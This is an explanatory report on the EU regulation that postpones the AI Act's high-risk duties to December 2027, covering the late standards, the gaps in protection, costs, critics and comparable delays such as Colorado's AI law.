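The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI and requires openness about others. Apart from the bans, its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Those duties were to start for the listed uses on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

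Parliament had approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the measures as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The regulation's preamble goes further, with a promise not to reduce protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

### What moved, what was added and what was loosened

| Duty | Earlier date | New date |
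|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| At least one national "sandbox", where firms test AI under supervision | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |

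The delay did not change the start dates of the eight original bans, including those on social scoring and emotion recognition at work, which have applied since February 2025. It also did not change the start date of the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Clancy (2026) pointed out to banks in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that companies also had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot, starting in August 2026.

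The regulation also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent ("nudifier" tools). The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. A company may not sell a system made for that purpose. It may sell a general system that can easily be made to produce such material only if it has installed reasonable safeguards.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, gained wider powers. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand documents and impose fines. National authorities still supervise the AI that banks provide.

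Several changes loosen the Act permanently:

- Companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.
- AI in machinery moves out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write similar requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" means that fewer AI features in products count as high-risk.
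- Small and medium-sized firms can use a simpler quality management system, a relief that only the very smallest firms had before. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), companies with fewer than 750 staff also get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.
- A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, although it is used in a listed field, still has to register it in a public database. It no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons.

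Some of these changes are simplification, such as the shorter form for small firms, which must still meet the same safety requirements. The weaker training duty and the removal of reasons from the database are modest deregulation. The Commission had wanted to abolish registration in the database altogether, but lawmakers refused.

### The late standards

Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the tools for meeting them were late. The AI Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate and that its provider manage its risks, but it doesn't specify how accurate the system must be or how the provider should manage the risks. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to fill in these details. If a company follows one, authorities presume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

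According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 they decided to skip the final vote on a draft if national members had already backed it in the public consultation, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary.

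One standard is now ready, covering the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, reports that it gained legal effect on October 14. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 35 more documents in development at the responsible committee, though the Act does not depend on all of them.

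The important standard on risk management is still a draft. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments on it from September 11 to November 11. CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers record-keeping among other things, has also gone out for comment. The quality management standard gained legal effect a little under a year after its consultation began. At that pace, the risk management standard would be ready around the end of August 2027, leaving firms three months to apply it.

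Speeding up these standards has a drawback, because they will determine how much protection the Act gives in practice. If the committee skips the final vote, it leaves the consultation comments for the next edition. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow, and a copy of the draft on risk management costs at least €173.40. Teresa Anjinho, the EU Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in adopting AI standards. In November 2026 she asked it to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

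The standards only partly explain the delay. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that they are voluntary and that a company can show compliance in other ways. She thinks the more substantial cause is that many governments had not set up the national authorities that enforce the Act, without which it cannot work. The regulation's preamble mentions both problems. Governments were therefore partly responsible for a problem that they then cited in the Council as a reason to postpone the law.

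### Which duties are missing

Lawmakers kept their promise in the sense that the text of most high-risk duties is unchanged, but nobody has to carry out those duties for 16 months. The table shows what this means for people rejected by software for a job or a loan.

| AI Act duty, missing until December 2027 | Nearest protection that already applies | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The provider checks its training data for bias | Laws against discrimination | The applicant has to suspect discrimination and find evidence of it |
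| The provider documents the system and makes it keep logs | The GDPR right to see one's own data | Records that nobody had to create |
| A trained person oversees the system and can overrule it | The GDPR right to human review of fully automated decisions | Decisions in which a person formally has the last word |
| Employers tell staff and applicants that they use such a system | The GDPR duty to tell people how a company uses their data | Notice to workers' representatives, unless national law requires it |
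| Lenders assess the effect of credit scoring on people's rights | GDPR impact assessments for risky uses of data | Effects that have little to do with data protection |

Borrowers are better protected in the meantime than job applicants. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies on it heavily. Since November 20, 2026, an EU directive on consumer credit has also given people the right to a human review and an explanation when a lender assesses them automatically. Job applicants have no equivalent. A directive on platform work does give some similar rights to people such as delivery riders, and governments had to put it into national law by December 2, 2026.

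Most of the existing laws apply after harm has occurred. A job applicant who suspects unfair treatment can complain, whereas the AI Act was supposed to make providers check a system for such faults before selling it. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes existing legislation as "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring" and gives hiring as an example. If the Commission is right, the other laws cannot fully replace the postponed duties.

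The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system. Lawmakers did not postpone that article, but they did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so people probably cannot use the right before December 2027. The duty to report serious incidents also depends on those rules, so the delay reduces the evidence about what happens in the meantime.

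Lawmakers could have let the simpler duties start on time, as they could have done with the parts of MiFID II that needed no new database. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell its staff that software is ranking them, or to choose someone to check the results. Hiring and credit systems also don't need approval from an outside certifying body, which among stand-alone uses is required only for biometric systems. The best defence of the delay is that the duties would not have worked properly in August 2026, because some providers would have guessed what the law required, others would have ignored it, and several countries had nobody to check. The public therefore loses less from the delay than full compliance would have given it.

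The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, made a similar suggestion in their joint opinion of January 20, 2026. They supported making the Act easier to apply but were concerned about postponing its main safeguards, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. They also wanted to keep the public registration and the training duty. Lawmakers kept a reduced form of the registration, weakened the training duty, and postponed the high-risk duties.

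The authorities had more success on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the Commission proposed to extend this to other AI. The final text allows it only where strictly necessary, as the authorities had asked. They also criticised the proposal for not explicitly involving data protection authorities in the new EU-level sandbox, according to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a Verfassungsblog essay by the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo. The final regulation requires the Commission to cover their involvement in its detailed rules.

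### Systems that may never have to comply

The delay will also affect people after December 2027, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. The 2024 text already contained this exemption, with a cut-off of August 2, 2026. The new regulation moves the cut-off to the new start dates, so systems launched in the intervening 16 months are exempt too.

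The regulation's preamble also clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model. A company that sells one copy of a CV-screening program in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. Employers who use the program are exempt too. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the harm from the delay. Suppose companies launch 120 new hiring systems, evenly spread over the 16 months. Each stays in use unchanged for four years and causes 10 unfair rejections a year that the duties would have prevented. By December 2027 the systems will have been in use for eight months on average and will have caused 800 unfair rejections. Over the rest of their four years they will cause another 4,000, so five-sixths of the harm would come after the delay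 ended.

The real proportion may be lower, because companies update software far more often than medical implants. The proportion depends on what counts as a significant design change. If retraining a model on new data counts, most commercial systems will lose the exemption within a year or two; otherwise, a company could keep it for a long time while changing how its product behaves. The rule also gives companies a reason to avoid larger improvements, as the exemption for older medical devices did.

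### Harm in hiring, credit and benefits

Software has already caused the kinds of harm that the postponed duties address.

- In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to stop scoring applicants by sex, first language, age and place of residence. The lender had turned down a man who would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.
- The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits, partly because its software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.
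- Amazon abandoned an experimental recruitment tool after its engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as Reuters reported in 2018.
- In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained to customers why its software had refused them credit cards.

The cases show that the harm is real, but they all predate the delay and don't show how common the harm is. They also support both sides of the argument over delay. Finland and Hamburg acted under laws that still apply, and the Finnish lender's scoring was so simple that it might not count as AI under the Act. The Dutch case shows how long harm can continue if the people affected have to discover it themselves. Amazon found its tool's fault by testing it before relying on it, which is roughly what the Act would require of every provider.

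AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises an analysis by nine rights organisations including Amnesty International, points out that AI is already used in workplaces, public services, policing and migration. The number of people harmed by the delay is unknown and may remain so.

### What the delay saves

The public cost figures are for single systems. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) says the Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. How much a company saves from a delay depends on how much of this cost is one-time and how much is annual.

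If the whole sum is a one-off cost, a company that postpones it by 16 months saves only the interest, about €1,300 to €2,200 at 4% a year. If it is a yearly cost, the company saves €32,000 to €54,000. The actual saving is probably closer to the lower range, because providers do most of the testing and documentation before they sell a system.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act offers a rough way to separate the two. It estimated that organisations using a high-risk system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, or about €6,700 to €10,700 over 16 months. Adding the interest gives a total saving of roughly €8,000 to €13,000 for a system with one user, about a third of the one-off cost. This total combines estimates from different years, and the seller and the user would share the saving.

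A company without a quality management system would save more. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance. By the same calculation, the delay would save such a company about €105,000 to €113,000. That is a lot for a start-up, though the regulation now also lets small firms meet this duty more simply.

The exemption for older systems can save a company more than the delay does. A system launched just before December 2027 and left unchanged for five years avoids the one-off cost and five years of oversight costs, about €49,000 to €80,000 in total. That is roughly six times the saving from the delay alone. Most of the potential saving therefore goes to companies that never comply, and the resulting loss of protection is permanent.

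The regulation's preamble emphasises another benefit of the delay. Companies that had to comply before the standards were ready might have had to do some of the work twice. If a company spent €40,400 in 2026 and then had to redo half of the work to match the standards, the delay would save it another €20,200. This saving is real and comes at little loss to the public, but it depends on the standards arriving well before the new date.

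### Whether it makes Europe more competitive

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presented the change as a way to strengthen competitiveness by reducing burdens while keeping standards high. The delay can account for only a small part of the €5 billion that the Commission expects the whole digital package to save by 2029. If companies saved €13,000 on each of 10,000 systems, the total would be a one-time saving of €130 million.

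Companies have welcomed the extra time. Clancy reports that banks saw the postponement as a breather. That shows they expected the duties to cost them something, but not that they will invest more. No meaningful evidence on investment can exist yet, because the regulation has been in force for only four months. Such evidence will also be hard to collect later, because the new date leaves no unaffected European group for comparison and AI investment is changing quickly everywhere for other reasons.

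There are two reasons to expect little effect from the delay. First, the AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU as well as European ones, so an American maker of hiring software gains the same 16 months as its German rival. European firms may still benefit more if they are smaller, since compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Second, the delay does not address Europe's fragmented markets or its shortage of capital for young companies, which Draghi and the OECD consider important causes of weak productivity.

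Uncertainty could also reduce the gain from delay. Companies learned only in July that they would not have to comply in August, so those that had prepared on time had already paid to do so. A company deciding now whether to prepare for December 2027 has to guess whether lawmakers will change the duties again.

### Critics on both sides

Raposo believes the Act demands too much of companies, but she thinks the delay solves very little. In her view, the problems lie in the law's design. The standards have to serve fields as different as health care, education and policing, so what works in one may be nearly meaningless in another. Too few certifying bodies can assess products that fall under several laws. Postponement leaves these problems in place and, she writes, "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". She considers the ban on nudifier tools a good rule because it deals with a specific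 problem.

Others find that the changes have made the law harder to follow. Jean Monnet Saar, a European law publication from Saarland University, criticised the proposal as a set of piecemeal technical changes based on complaints companies and others had raised in workshops. It said even specialists struggle to interpret these changes. The Good Lobby (2026), a civic organisation, also thinks the omnibus may have complicated matters. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because companies now have to read the 2024 law together with its amendments and keep track of several start dates.

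The rights organisations make the opposite complaint, that the delay goes too far. They argue that the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, money and enforcement instead of reopening it, and they object to the weak evidence and the lack of a proper impact assessment. They also worry about the precedent. AlgorithmWatch warns that if lawmakers can reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies can use that time as a second chance to weaken it.

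The two groups disagree about how strict the law should be, but both say the Commission should have concentrated on getting the standards and authorities ready. Their disagreement matters more for the decisions still to come. Civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Meanwhile, the Commission is preparing a "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of its digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes the check as the second step in simplifying those laws and gives its planned date as the first quarter of 2027, at least eight months before the postponed duties start.

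### Colorado

Colorado's AI law shows what can happen to such a law during a postponement. In May 2024 the state adopted the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

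In August 2025 Colorado legislators tried to rewrite the state's AI law in a special session but could not agree, so they only moved its start date to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It still requires companies to tell people when they use the systems it covers, and to offer an explanation and a chance of human review to anyone who receives an unfavourable decision.

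The postponement gave opponents five more months to agree on a replacement before any company had to comply, but it did not cause the repeal, since the governor had wanted changes from the day he signed the law. Colorado was not waiting for a technical standard, so the delay's only purpose was to allow more negotiation. The federal delay of the payday-lending rule was similar in that respect.

### Which delays this one resembles

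The EU's reason for delaying its AI rules is closest to its reason for postponing MiFID II, which was that companies would otherwise have had to build systems before they knew the detailed rules. But under MiFID II, firms had stable technical rules to work from for most of the extra year, while only one standard has legal effect a quarter of the way into the AI delay.

The exemption for older systems resembles the one for medical devices, but device makers had to meet interim deadlines to get the extra time, while AI providers do not have to do anything before December 2027 to benefit from the delay. The interim deadlines in the AI regulation apply to officials and certifying bodies. The Commission, for example, has to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties start. Certifying bodies that already assess products under other laws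 must apply for approval under the Act by January 28, 2028. No one could learn from either deadline whether the makers of hiring software were getting ready.

For strong customer authentication, regulators left the law in force and held back only the penalties. The EU could have done something similar with AI by letting the duties start in August 2026 and temporarily not fining providers who were waiting for a standard. People could then have relied on the duties sooner, and systems launched after August 2026 would not have become exempt.

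The delay also resembles the one for sustainability reporting, because lawmakers postponed duties and loosened the law under the same programme. So far the loosening has been much milder. The sustainability omnibus exempted about 90% of the companies previously covered, while nearly all the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI are still due to apply in full. The new dates are fixed. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it decided the standards and guidance were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible ones, but lawmakers chose certainty. They can still move the dates again, as they did for medical devices, and the fitness check will give them an occasion to consider it.
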